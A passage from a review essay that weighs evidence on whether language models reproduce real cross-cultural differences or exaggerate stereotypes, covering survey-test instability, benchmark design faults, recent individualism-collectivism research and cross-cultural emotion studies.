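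The second step holds for some models and tests, as the studies above show, but even where both steps hold, the conclusion does not follow. A stereotype can have the right direction too. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) expresses this mathematically for political groups, and the same formula works for countries:

stereotyped mean for India = India's mean + γ × (India's mean − US mean)

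γ (gamma) measures how strongly the stereotype exaggerates. In the invented survey on family duty, the averages were 3.8 for India and 3.2 for the United States. With γ at 0.5, the stereotyped means are 4.1 for India and 2.9 for the United States, so the gap doubles from 0.6 to 1.2. In general, the exaggeration ratio is 1 + 2γ. Model A's answers, 4.6 and 2.4, correspond to a γ of about 1.33. Any positive γ leaves the direction correct, so a test of direction alone would pass all of these stereotypes.

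Models can greatly exaggerate a real difference between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared people's survey answers with those that models, including Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and Llama-70B, gave for simulated people. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers.

Niszczota and colleagues reply that national stereotypes are too inaccurate to explain GPT-4's success. They cite a review in which only 17% of 141 correlations between national stereotypes and measured personality were above 0.30, though the share was 43% in the few studies with representative samples. This is a reasonable point against stereotypes in general, but even if most national stereotypes are inaccurate, those about Americans and South Koreans can still be right, especially if the only test is which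 group scores lower.

### Telling knowledge from recitation

A better test would use countries where recent data disagree with Hofstede's textbook scores, because a model that repeats the textbook would give different answers there from one that has learned from how people live. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) has possible examples in Mexico and Taiwan, which had the highest individualism scores in its human data but score only 30 and 17 on the index used by Luo and colleagues. The models' results were mixed, and the surprising human scores come from one dataset, so they would need confirmation before anyone used them to mark a model wrong. The high score for Japan in the advice audit by Jeripity Venkata is not a usable example, because it came from the wrong survey questions.

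Another test is whether models can distinguish countries that textbooks treat alike. The index used by Luo and colleagues has a single score for "Arab countries", but Eriksson and colleagues had separate ratings of everyday behaviour from Algeria and Saudi Arabia, collected with the same Arabic questionnaire. They compared the difference between the two countries in the survey with the difference in each model's estimates. A slope of 1 would mean that the model had recovered the surveyed difference in full. For GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the slopes were between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic, so none of the models came close to reproducing the difference found in the survey.

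The same researchers also tested whether the models knew how norms in 26 societies had changed since the early 2000s, which a fixed picture of each culture would not show. When they left out questions about listening to music on headphones, where the change is well known, the correlation between real and estimated change was 0.35 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and close to zero for the other three models.

But the models were much better on some subjects. GPT-5's estimates of where people disapprove of kissing in various situations had an average correlation of 0.62 with the survey, compared with 0.58 for flirting and 0.07 for talking. This is better evidence for the view than a match with Hofstede's index, because the benchmark is what people in each society said about specific behaviour. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in matters they find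 vulgar. If so, models have learned real differences mainly on subjects where people comment on them, which could well include family duty.

Researchers can also test whether a model has learned a group's view of itself or outsiders' view of it. They ask members of the group to describe themselves, ask outsiders to answer as if they were members, and see which set of answers the model's persona resembles more. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) did this with models including GPT-4 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, for groups such as Black women and White men. According to the summary in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), the personas tended to sound more like the outsiders. For some groups, outsiders overstated how hard members' lives were, and the models overstated it further. A version with Indians describing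 themselves and Americans imitating Indians would directly test the claim that models reproduce real cultural differences.

Differences between generations could provide another test. In *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural*, Chinese students explained behaviour more by circumstances after reminders of Chinese culture, and more by personal traits after reminders of American culture. Older adults, born before China's economic reforms of 1978, showed no such shift. A researcher could give a model the same reminders while it answers as a Chinese student and then as a Chinese pensioner. A model that had learned only that Chinese people think holistically should respond to the reminders in the same way in both roles.

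## The view that the tests create the patterns they report

People who hold the first three views agree that a model's answers show something about the model. Sceptics doubt this for two reasons. Some argue that the answers are too unstable to interpret, because a trivial change to a question can alter them as much as changing the country does. Others object that the tests treat each country as a single culture, and so find a single culture in each. Rewording a test would change the result if the first group is right, but if the second is right, the result could stay the same every time and still be misleading.

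### Three assumptions behind survey tests

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, make the case for instability. They tested three assumptions that researchers rely on when they give models human surveys:

- stability: a model's apparent cultural leaning stays much the same when the format of a test changes but its meaning does not;
- extrapolability: a model that matches a culture on a few issues will match it on others;
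- steerability: a prompt can reliably make a model answer as people from a particular culture would.

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2411.

Khan and colleagues tested the stability of models' answers using 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered on four-point scales. They reversed the order of the options, or had the models write out the chosen option instead of its number. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a third of a step on a four-point scale.

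A second stability test used job applications. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters into contrasting pairs, such as an individualist and a collectivist version, with 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. Khan and colleagues then tested which letter in each pair the five models favored. They varied whether the models compared the letters or rated them separately, whether the models gave reasons, how many points the scale had, and whether the models answered as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

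For individualism, only the number of points and the role made a statistically significant difference. The role had the larger effect, but it was not an entirely trivial change, because the applicant's instruction mentioned "your skills and career aspirations", which could reasonably favour the more individualist letter.

To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues had each model complete Hofstede's 24-question survey as people from 13 countries, for 65 countries in all. They grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then checked whether fewer dimensions gave the same groups. They measured agreement on an index where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Agreement was close to chance with only a few dimensions and rose above 0.8 with most of them, partly because five of the six dimensions are nearly the full set.

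Human scores showed the same pattern, so this flaw is not specific to models. But it means that a model's individualism on one survey doesn't reliably predict the rest of its apparent culture.

To test steerability, Khan and colleagues had the models answer the 180 questions as people from each of the 15 countries. With an ordinary persona prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. With a prompt that a program had optimised on half of the questions, the ratio was 1.94. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from another country are a better stand-in for a population than a model is.

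The lower ratio is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the human answers appear to be national averages while a model gives one answer per question. If the standard deviation between countries is 0.114, two national averages typically differ by about 0.16. If a person's answers typically differed from their own country's average by 0.3 (an invented but realistic figure), that person's ratio would be about 1.9, nearly the same as the models'. By the same arithmetic, a ratio of 6.14 would mean that the models' answers typically differ from people's by almost the full length of the scale, so the scoring may contain an error.

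The persona prompt may also have encouraged exaggeration. It told the model that others would read its answer, and that its goal was to convince them that a "typical person" from the country had chosen it.

### A preference that depends on the answer options

Khan and colleagues also show how a narrow design can produce a misleading conclusion. Earlier in 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China well above lives in the United States. Their method required the model to choose between two outcomes.

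Khan and colleagues paired 11 countries in every combination and asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one or the other. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, its answers ranked some countries above others. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, and all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

A forced choice can therefore make a tiny preference look like a firm hierarchy. But the five-point result does not prove that GPT-4o treats all nationalities equally, since post-training may have taught it to say so when asked directly. A researcher who reported only one of these results would give a false picture of GPT-4o.

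Family questions can have the same problem. A test that offers only "follow your own wishes" and "obey your parents" will classify a model as individualist or collectivist even if the model normally suggests a compromise. The advice audit by Jeripity Venkata avoided this because the models wrote freely and the judges could give a balanced answer a score of 3.

### Noise in single models, a lean in all of them

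More recently, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured how much of the variation in models' answers is noise. They used ten survey questions that place countries on a well-known map of values, with one axis running from survival to self-expression and the other from traditional to secular values. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and its smaller version GPT-4o-mini, three sizes of Qwen2.5, Yi-6B, Mistral-7B, Llama3.1-8B, Phi3-Mini, Gemma2-2B and the Arabic-focused AceGPT-7B. For each model and question, they calculated:

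noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across rewordings) ÷ spread between models

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 scorable pairs of model and question (42%). Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model, Mistral-7B, 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between real countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings.

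Even so, with neutral instructions, all ten models that gave enough answers to be placed on the map were on its self-expression side. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) had earlier found that five GPT models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

These results are compatible because the "signal" in the ratio is the difference between models. If every model leans the same way, they differ little from each other, and the ratio can be high even if the shared lean is real. The 42% is therefore a good reason to distrust claims that one model is more Western than another, but it is not evidence against a lean they all share.

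Nguyen and Ahmad attribute the lean more to the survey than to training data. But they tested only in English, and the 20 models that Haslett and colleagues tested leaned American in Chinese as well. Whatever its cause, the lean is not the same as individualism about family. The ten questions cover subjects such as trust, petitions, abortion and national pride, and none concerns duties to relatives.

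### Two models and a "machine culture"

Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 eight tasks in English and Chinese, with 100 runs for each combination of task, model and language. For the two drawing tasks, they used the image models DALL-E 3 and iRAG-1.0. The tasks measured styles of thinking and feeling that differ between East Asians and North Americans. In one, the models chose which two of three things, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog, belong together. East Asians more often pair the seagull with the sky, where it flies, and Americans more often with the dog, since both are animals.

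The country where a model was built did not predict its style. Across 18 measures from the eight tasks, the differences between the American and Chinese models matched the human pattern on seven and contradicted it on nine. The differences between English and Chinese prompts matched it on eight and contradicted it on seven. There was no significant difference on the remaining measures.

ERNIE sometimes gave more "East Asian" answers in English than in Chinese. It mentioned more background objects when describing a scene in English, and its score for pairing things by relationship was 6.78 in English and 5.30 in Chinese. GPT-4o's scene descriptions hardly differed between the languages, and its pairing score was higher in Chinese (8.90) than in English (7.30), consistent with the human pattern. The two models' average pairing scores were nearly the same in Chinese (7.10) and English (7.04)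 because the large effects of language on each model went in opposite directions.

Hu and colleagues propose that models have a "machine culture", a set of regularities that emerges from training and belongs to no human group. In one of their examples, ERNIE was asked how often it would ideally like to feel calm, pleasant emotions, and it gave the highest possible rating in all 100 English runs. Hu and colleagues attribute this to post-training, which they think hides any cultural differences by making the assistant relentlessly positive.

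A simpler explanation is that the differences come from noise and post-training. The noise could come from the wording of the prompts. Each task had only one prompt in each language, so Hu and colleagues in effect tested one English wording and one Chinese wording 100 times each. That is enough runs to rule out random variation between runs as the cause of differences this large, but it doesn't rule out an effect of wording. The two wordings were not always equivalent. In a task about an unpunctual colleague, the English prompt calls the colleague "Z" and the Chinese one uses an ordinary name, Xiao Li. Khan and colleagues' results suggest that even smaller changes can matter. A post-training effect is plausible but also untested, since Hu and colleagues did not examine either model before post-training.

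The simpler explanation seems better for now. The idea of a "machine culture" does not predict which way a model will differ from people, and ERNIE and GPT-4o do not resemble each other. When they described their ideal state, ERNIE used an average of 1.88 words for excited, positive feelings and GPT-4o used 0.06. The idea would be more convincing if the same non-human profile appeared in many models and persisted when the tests were reworded.

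A model's origin may still matter for values. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) found that Western models prioritized autonomy and Chinese models prioritized harmony. Hu and colleagues mostly measured attention, reasoning and emotion, so both findings could be right.

### How a test can reward essentialism

The second complaint, about countries and cultures, comes mainly from anthropology. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, examined 20 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models. They identified six recurring faults. Their table actually has 21 entries, and the number with each fault is in brackets:

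- relying on sources such as Reddit and Wikipedia, which overrepresent Western, male and urban people (20);
- letting a few annotators stand for a whole group (16);
- reducing moral judgments to rating scales or yes-or-no answers (7);
- treating countries as cultures (6);
- treating the majority's answer as the correct one (6);
- removing the social and historical context from questions (4).

The counts are only a rough guide. One of the entries, CoCo-LM, is a method for training language models, not a benchmark. AlKhamissi and colleagues did not run any models, so they show that the faults are common but not how much the faults change the scores.

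Two of the faults are especially harmful together. Some benchmarks contain statements that begin "In Chinese culture", and some use a majority vote to decide which answer is right. Suppose a benchmark with ten questions about family decisions did both. On each question, 60% of Chinese respondents say one should defer to one's parents, and 60% of American respondents say one should decide for oneself. The benchmark would then count "defer" as the correct answer for China and "decide" as the correct answer for the United States on all ten questions.

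A model that always answers "defer" for China and "decide" for the United States scores 100%, while a model whose answers vary as people's do scores 60% on average, as would a randomly chosen Chinese or American person. The first model widens a gap of 20 percentage points to 100, an exaggeration ratio of 5, and erases all disagreement within each country. Developers who used this benchmark to improve their models would be training them to stereotype.

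Scoring models against the full range of people's answers would remove this incentive. Many survey-based studies already compare models with averages or distributions, so the objection applies less to them. But they still sort people by country, which can mislead in Western countries too. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) discusses the claim that ChatGPT sounds American when it frames gun control as a matter of individual liberty. Many Americans care more about public safety, so a model that always took the liberty view would misrepresent them.

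A survey's format can also affect the human answers. Oh and colleagues cite evidence that Chinese and Japanese respondents prefer the middle of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily give high scores. Part of a measured gap between countries may therefore come from how people use the scale, and a model that failed to reproduce that part would look worse than it is.

### Which findings recur

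Instability is a poor explanation for an effect that recurs across models, languages and question formats, because noise is unlikely to shift results in the same direction every time. Khan and colleagues themselves say their work does not show that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid.

A shared fault in the tests could still produce a recurring effect, so researchers need to vary the format. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), which tested models including GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, used five wordings of each task. Scores on a values questionnaire varied by 9.3% across the wordings, but decisions in realistic scenarios varied by only 2.5%. Findings about advice may therefore be more robust than findings from questionnaires. Questionnaires may also be a poor guide to advice. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) reports that Shen and colleagues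 found only a weak correlation between the values they measured in models and what the models did in scenarios where those values mattered.

The main findings behind the first three views meet the standard to very different degrees:

| Finding | Models | Languages | Formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral answers are closer to Americans' than to Chinese people's | 20 | English and Chinese | Two questionnaires |
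| Advice favours autonomy when the user names no country | 3 | Eight of nine, all except Hindi | One |
| Texts present Americans or white people as the ordinary case and others through culture or tradition | 8 | Mainly English | Portraits, descriptions of customs, interviews |
| Asia-Pacific personas feel more shame | Clearest in 2 of 4 | English | One |
| Chinese prompts draw more collectivist answers | 2, but no overall effect in 8 newer ones | English and Chinese | Several |

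The first and third findings come closest. The American lean on moral questions is hard to dismiss, especially since Nguyen and Ahmad found a similar lean in a mostly different set of models. But it does not extend to every subject. Eriksson and colleagues found that models' default ratings of everyday behaviour matched those of several other societies better than those of the United States. The tendency to explain other people through their culture appears in very different kinds of text, but researchers still need to test it in more languages.

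Models' advice consistently favors autonomy across languages, but all the evidence comes from dilemmas in which the user usually wants more freedom. The claim that this advice is more individualist than the users' societies is not adequately supported, because the audit compared the advice with the wrong survey questions.

The finding about shame is weaker. Kamruzzaman and colleagues single out shame in Asia-Pacific personas for Gemma and GPT-4o-mini, but report more fear in African personas for all four models. Llama's three explanations of the quarrel over a house come from one small model and one event, so they can illustrate a stereotype but not show that it is common.

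The effect that Lu, Song and Zhang reported from prompting in Chinese also failed to replicate, though the test may be partly responsible. In their replication, Sun and Wang made the models justify every answer, which the original study had not done. In Khan and colleagues' cover-letter test, asking for reasons significantly changed the models' preferences on three of Hofstede's six dimensions, although individualism was not one of them.

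Researchers have found lost variation in many models and on subjects from personality to religion. But they often measure it by repeating one prompt, which makes the finding unusually open to the sceptics' objection that the test creates the pattern.

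## How individualist or collectivist countries are, by current human evidence

Whether a model exaggerates Japanese collectivism or has learned a real difference depends on how collectivist people in Japan are. If they are about as individualist as Americans, a model that explains their behavior by group loyalty is repeating a stereotype, but if they are much more collectivist, a model that treats both alike may be taking Western behavior as the default. Psychologists have argued for decades about how collectivist different countries are, and the results of two large recent studies appear to conflict for East Asia.

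### The difference that questionnaires missed

In the 1990s, psychologists wrote questionnaires to measure how individualist or collectivist a person is, using statements such as "I feel good when I cooperate with others". They expected East Asians to score as more collectivist than North Americans, but East Asians often did not. *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (Heine, Lehman and colleagues, 2002) collected 76 published comparisons that used 21 measures. The difference was in the expected direction in 42 of them and in the opposite direction in 34. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about four times in ten.

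Talhelm, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *How a misunderstanding knocked 30 years of collectivism research off course*, describe a review of 76 studies that also found no reliable difference. This may be the same result, since the number matches. If so, the 76 are comparisons between parts of questionnaires, and one study can supply several.

Counting only the direction of each difference gives a tiny difference as much weight as a huge one. A meta-analysis by Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier also measured the size of the differences, but it too found little difference. Heine and colleagues report that it found Japanese and Korean respondents just as collectivist as Americans, and Americans only slightly more individualist. The same analysis found Americans more collectivist than Filipinos and Tanzanians, according to *Why Your Understanding of Collectivism Is Probably Wrong*, an earlier article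 by Thomas Talhelm published by the Association for Psychological Science.

Most researchers doubted the questionnaires, but some accepted these results and gave up the expectation. Takano and Osaka argued that the image of a collectivist Japan is an inaccurate stereotype that formed between the Meiji Restoration of 1868 and the Second World War, when unusual circumstances pressed Japanese people to act collectively.

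### How people use a rating scale

One possible explanation was response style, a habit of using a rating scale in a particular way whatever the question. People in some countries agree more readily, even with statements that psychologists wrote as opposites, such as one about doing one's own thing and one about the pleasure of spending time with others. If this habit adds half a point to every answer, it raises a country's individualism and collectivism scores equally, so subtracting one score from the other removes the effect. A preference for the middle of the scale is harder to correct because it shrinks the differences between scores.

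Heine and colleagues put more weight on the reference-group effect. People judge themselves against those around them, so a Japanese student who rates her own independence has other Japanese people in mind, while a Canadian has other Canadians in mind. A simple way to express this is to let w be the weight, from 0 to 1, that people give to the comparison with their compatriots:

reported gap = (1 − w) × real gap

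If w is 0.5, the questionnaire shows only half of the real difference between two countries, and if w is 1, it shows none.

If a language model had learned the real difference from novels and news reports, measuring it against a questionnaire with w at 0.5 would give an exaggeration ratio of 2, and researchers would wrongly conclude that it exaggerates. Concrete questions, such as whether someone's parents live with them, leave much less room for this error.

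To test the effect, Heine and colleagues first showed a standard questionnaire to 14 academics who specialised in Japan, none of them psychologists. For each of the 23 statements, most of them expected the traditional difference between Japanese people and North Americans, and for 16 they were close to unanimous.

The researchers then gave the questionnaire to 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. With the usual wording, the Canadians scored higher on independence but no lower on interdependence. When both groups rated themselves against people from the other country, the expected differences appeared clearly on both measures.

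A Canadian who compares herself with "most Japanese" may be comparing herself with a stereotype. Heine and colleagues therefore also compared groups within the same country, using questions that did not mention any comparison. People in the same country presumably judge themselves against similar people. Canadians of Asian descent scored lower on independence and higher on interdependence than Canadians of European descent. Japanese people who had never lived in the West differed in the same way from those who had. Between the two countries, however, Canadians scored higher than Japanese people on both measures.

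These results are good evidence that reference groups distort comparisons between countries. However, the differences within countries were small, at 1% to 4% of the variance, and Japanese people who choose to go abroad may have been more independent before they left. The effect also cannot explain why the Canadians scored higher on interdependence, because according to the formula, comparing oneself with compatriots can shrink a gap between two averages to nothing but cannot reverse it. Their higher scores on both scales look more like the result of a response style.

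### Collectivism as duty

Talhelm and colleagues accept that both distortions exist, but think the main problem was the idea of collectivism itself. The old questionnaires mixed two things. One is what they call "warm fuzzy" collectivism, a general warmth towards other people. *Westerners are warm fuzzy collectivists, not competitive egoists* (Rutar, 2026) describes it in more detail. This kind of collectivism includes a dislike of competition and makes little distinction between close relations and strangers. The other is "responsibilism", the belief that people have binding duties to those close to them, such as parents and other relatives.

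Rutar gives two examples of statements about warmth and competition, which people rated from 1 to 7:

| Statement | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| "Winning is everything" | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| "My relationships with others are more important than my own accomplishments" | 3.7 | 4.6 |

Cultural psychologists had overwhelmingly guessed the opposite in both cases. A general tendency to agree cannot explain these answers, because the Chinese respondents agreed more than the Americans with one statement and less with the other. A tendency to choose answers near the midpoint, 4, may explain part of the pattern, since both Chinese averages are closer to it. But that would not explain why the Chinese average for relationships is below 4 when the American one is above it.

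Responses to statements about duties follow a different pattern. For example, people in collectivist cultures agree more with "We should keep our aging parents with us at home," according to Talhelm's article for the Association for Psychological Science.

Talhelm and colleagues built a questionnaire around such duties and published the results in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2026. They surveyed 12,247 people in 100 countries, according to ResponseSource's press release *New study challenges traditional cultural ideas about collectivism*. Africa and South Asia scored highest, followed by East, Southeast and Central Asia. North America, Europe and Australia scored lowest. The sample averages about 122 people per country, which is enough to compare regions but not to rank neighbouring countries with much confidence.

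The scores also correlated with behaviour, including, according to the press release, how many people live alone, whether people give blood for family or for strangers, and whether they expect others to lie for a friend in court. Responsibilism predicted these better than older collectivism scales did. Dolan (2026), in *Massive study upends our understanding of the psychology of collectivism*, adds that responsibilism is closely linked to living in multigenerational households.

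The household result is the least surprising, because the view that ageing parents should live with their children is itself about household arrangements. Housing costs and pensions also affect who lives together. The blood donation result is better evidence, because giving blood for a relative has little in common with living with one.

It is less clear that the old concept was the main problem. The new statements are about duty, but they are also more concrete, and concrete questions should weaken the reference-group effect. Heine and colleagues cite a study by Peng, Nisbett and Wong that compared values in China and the United States. The results matched experts' predictions when the researchers used concrete scenarios, but not when they used ordinary ratings. Testing equally concrete statements about warmth would help separate the two explanations.

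Downes (2026), in *Defining collectivism as duties in relationships rather than generalized warmth*, thinks the study may have found a mistake, but objects to its "loaded terminology" and suspects it could mislead readers. "Warm fuzzy" does sound dismissive, although a more neutral name would not change the results.

### A new index of countries

In *Individualism–collectivism* (*Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, volume 130), Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues (2026) set out to replace Hofstede's country scores, which came mostly from IBM employees. They use nationally representative answers to the World Values Survey (WVS) and the European Values Study from 102 countries and territories. They define individualism as freedom instead of conformity, tolerance of differences instead of exclusion, and equality instead of discrimination.

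Sweden is the most individualist country, scoring 75.7 out of 100, according to *New Global Study debunks East vs West Cultural Stereotypes* (Harris, 2025). Great Britain scores 69.4 and the United States about 62. Japan's score differs from that of the United States by only 2.2 points, and South Korea and Taiwan also score highly on individualism. Bangladesh, Egypt and Myanmar are the most collectivist.

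Judged against the new index, Hofstede's scores overstated individualism in English-speaking Western countries by 27 points and collectivism in East Asian ones by 22. Together, these errors would widen the gap between the two groups by 49 points, so a model that had learned the textbook contrast would greatly exaggerate the difference.

Japan's position is not entirely new. Komisarof and Akaliyski note that an earlier revision gave Japan 62 and the United States 60, and that several other measures put them close together. Hofstede's own ranking had Japan slightly above the middle for individualism, so memorising it would not lead a model to put Japan at the collectivist extreme. Jeripity Venkata may therefore have been right to suspect an outdated stereotype of Japan, even though the advice audit's benchmark could not show one.

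What the index measures is clearer from its questions. The study's supplement, *Online Supplementary Materials (SOM) for "Individualism-Collectivism"*, lists 24 indicators in six groups. Only two of them concern what people owe their parents, namely whether making one's parents proud is a main goal in life and whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care. The others include:

- whether children should learn independence, imagination, obedience and religious faith;
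- how important religion is and how often people attend services;
- whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce;
- whether people object to immigrants or homosexuals as neighbours;
- whether homosexuality, abortion, divorce and casual sex are justifiable.

Across countries, the answers to these questions tend to rise and fall together. A single component accounts for 75% of the variation in the scores for the six groups, which is a reasonable argument for combining them but does not settle what the combined index measures. The index correlates with a separate measure of collectivism at 0.86, and with low perceived corruption at 0.91. Akaliyski and colleagues count such links in the index's favour because they expect individualism to flourish in secure, well-governed societies, but a sceptic could call it an index of liberal values.

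The choice of name affects how to interpret models' answers. Haslett and colleagues tested 20 models, whose answers leaned towards those of Americans partly on questions about homosexuality, casual sex, abortion and divorce. The new index counts accepting any of these as individualist, so by that definition, the models' lean was partly towards individualism.

### Why the two accounts differ on East Asia

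The two studies agree about much of the world. Both put the West towards the individualist end and many African and South Asian societies towards the collectivist end. They part over East Asia because they count different things:

| | Duties in close relationships | Reconstructed country index |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as collectivist | Binding obligations to family and other close relations | Conformity, exclusion of people who are different, and unequal treatment |
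| East Asia | More collectivist than the West | Japan close to the United States; South Korea and Taiwan also individualist |
| Most collectivist | Africa and South Asia | Bangladesh, Egypt and Myanmar |

A woman in Seoul might never go to a religious service, think divorce is acceptable, want her daughter to be independent, and still never let her mother live alone. Most of her answers would count as individualist in the reconstructed index, but she would score high on responsibilism. An American who attends church every week, condemns abortion and divorce, and expects his parents to move to a retirement community would show the reverse pattern, and neither person's views would be contradictory.

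Religion probably explains part of Japan's high score. Komisarof and Akaliyski cite evidence that East Asian societies emphasize secularism and personal autonomy more than Western ones do, and gender equality less. They also quote the political scientist Ronald Inglehart and the sociologist Wayne Baker, who found American values much more traditional than those of any other equally prosperous society. A secular country can therefore match the United States on a combined score while differing from it on some questions.

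The conflict may also be smaller than the table suggests. The regional ranking for responsibilism covers East Asia as a whole, so it does not show where Japan or Taiwan ranks. Another measure, the Global Collectivism Index, focuses on how families actually live. Rutar reports that it correlates with responsibilism, but Komisarof and Akaliyski report that it gives Japan and the United States the same score. Perhaps Japanese people endorse stronger family duties than Americans but live in similar households, or perhaps Japan differs from its neighbours.

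A third definition would change the answer again. Komisarof and Akaliyski point out that the extended family has weakened in Japan, while companies and university clubs can demand intense loyalty. They drew different conclusions. Komisarof, an American who has spent 27 years in Japan, considers it clearly more collectivist than the United States, while Akaliyski finds it far more individualist than people assume.

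Critics of language models can therefore be more confident in treating India as collectivist than in treating Japan that way. South Asia scores high on responsibilism, and the earlier revision of Hofstede's scores also places South Asian countries among the most collectivist. If a model describes family duty as more common in India than in the United States, current evidence supports the direction of that difference, though the model may still exaggerate its size or explain it badly. The same comparison for Japan needs to specify which kind of collectivism it refers to.

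### Collectivist values with independent selves

Latin America departs from the usual contrast in a different way. Krys, Vignoles and colleagues (2022), in *Outside the "Cultural Binary"*, reviewed evidence that Latin American societies hold collectivist values at least as strongly as East Asian ones. Yet in most of the senses that psychologists measure, people there see themselves as independent at least as much as Westerners do. Krys and colleagues suggest that herding, frontier settlement and religious heritage may help explain this combination.

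If they are right, a country's values don't reliably indicate how its people see themselves. A model might correctly describe family as very important in Mexico but wrongly predict from this that a Mexican employee will be reluctant to speak up or stand out. Komisarof and Akaliyski cite a study that found seven separate dimensions of independence, with Japan and the United States both above average on some and below average on others.

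### Duty and harmony in models' explanations

East Asians and Westerners differ in the expected direction on statements about duties to parents, but often not on statements about warmth and cooperation, where the difference is sometimes reversed. This suggests that "duty to parents" is a better-supported explanation than "harmony" of how China differs from the United States. Applying these findings to language models' explanations is an inference, because none of the studies examined such explanations.

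Other evidence also suggests that life in collectivist societies is not always harmonious. In a study that Talhelm describes for the Association for Psychological Science, Chinese and American participants read about situations such as an eager coworker offering to check an important project, and wrote what might happen next. Worry that the coworker had bad intentions appeared in 38% of the Chinese responses and 16% of the American ones. The Chinese participants nevertheless described coworkers as more like a family. Within China, such wariness was more common in rice-growing areas than in wheat-growing ones, even though rice farmers had long depended on one another for irrigation and labour.

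Some mentions of harmony can still be accurate. Talhelm also cites an anthropologist who lived in Japanese rice-farming villages, where people acted harmoniously partly to hide their grudges. Harmony may therefore accurately describe how people try to behave in public, but not how they feel about each other. A model's explanation that a Chinese employee avoided an open argument to keep the peace is better supported than an explanation that the employee felt close to everyone in the office.

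Explaining people's behaviour by their duty to their parents can be just as lazy. Large majorities in Russia and France also feel responsible for ageing parents, so this duty is not unique to Asia. It also explains only situations that affect someone's parents. For example, it could explain why a couple quarrelled over a bedroom for the man's mother in their new house, but not why they quarrelled over the colour of the kitchen.

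## Whether models match people's emotions across cultures

Many of the explanations that critics object to are about feelings, such as the shame of an imaginary Chinese spouse. Models could misdescribe these feelings by exaggerating, losing variation, shrinking a real gap between countries (erasure), or getting the direction of that gap wrong (reversal). To tell these errors apart, researchers need a prediction about how emotions differ between societies, along with human data that support it.

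The usual prediction is based on how emotions affect relationships. Engaging emotions, such as friendliness and guilt, connect people. Disengaging emotions, such as pride and anger, assert the self. *Cultural Differences in Emotion Suppression in Belgian and Japanese Couples* places these at opposite ends of a scale and sadness at neither end. Each end includes both pleasant and unpleasant emotions, so the distinction doesn't depend on whether an emotion feels good or bad.

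Emotions that fit the relationships a culture values tend to be the most common and intense there, according to a review by De Leersnyder, Boiger and Mesquita (2013), *Cultural regulation of emotion*. Engaging emotions should therefore be stronger in collectivist societies and disengaging ones in individualist societies. In two studies by Kitayama, Mesquita and Karasawa (2006), Japanese participants reported feeling engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, and Americans reported the opposite.

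In April 2026, Bhattacharyya and colleagues reported that language models neither widened the emotional contrast between the two societies nor gave everyone the American pattern. Stereotyping both societies would have produced the first result, and a Western default would have produced the second.

### Six models and 598 people

Their benchmark was a 2024 study by the psychologist Cristina Salvador and colleagues, with 198 European Americans, 197 Mexicans and 203 Chileans. The participants imagined talking with friends and family about a success or failure in an exam, or about something good or bad that had happened to people close to them. They rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express 12 emotions, eight of which were social:

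| | Engaging | Disengaging |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Closeness to others, friendly feelings | Self-esteem, pride |
| Negative | Shame, guilt | Anger, frustration |

One table in the paper by Bhattacharyya and colleagues swaps anger and guilt, but their text and appendix use the classification above. The swap is probably a misprint, since they report that their method reproduced all the original findings on the human data.

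The researchers gave the same questions to DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o-mini (the appendix lists o4-mini, a different model), Gemini 2.5 Flash, Phi 4, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 32B. Each model answered 48 prompts 190 times for each of three personas, for a total of 164,160 answers across the six models. The prompts for the Mexican and Chilean personas were in Spanish, as in the human study. The researchers later repeated those prompts in English.

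| Human finding | Models that matched it | Models that matched it with all prompts in English |
|---|---|---|
| Latin Americans express engaging emotions more than disengaging ones | 6 | 6 |
| European Americans express disengaging emotions more than engaging ones | 0 | 0 |
| Among positive emotions, engaging ones are stronger | 6 | 6 |
| That gap is larger for Latin Americans | 0 | 4 |
| Among negative emotions, disengaging ones are stronger | 5 | 5 |
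| That gap is larger for European Americans | 2 | 4 |
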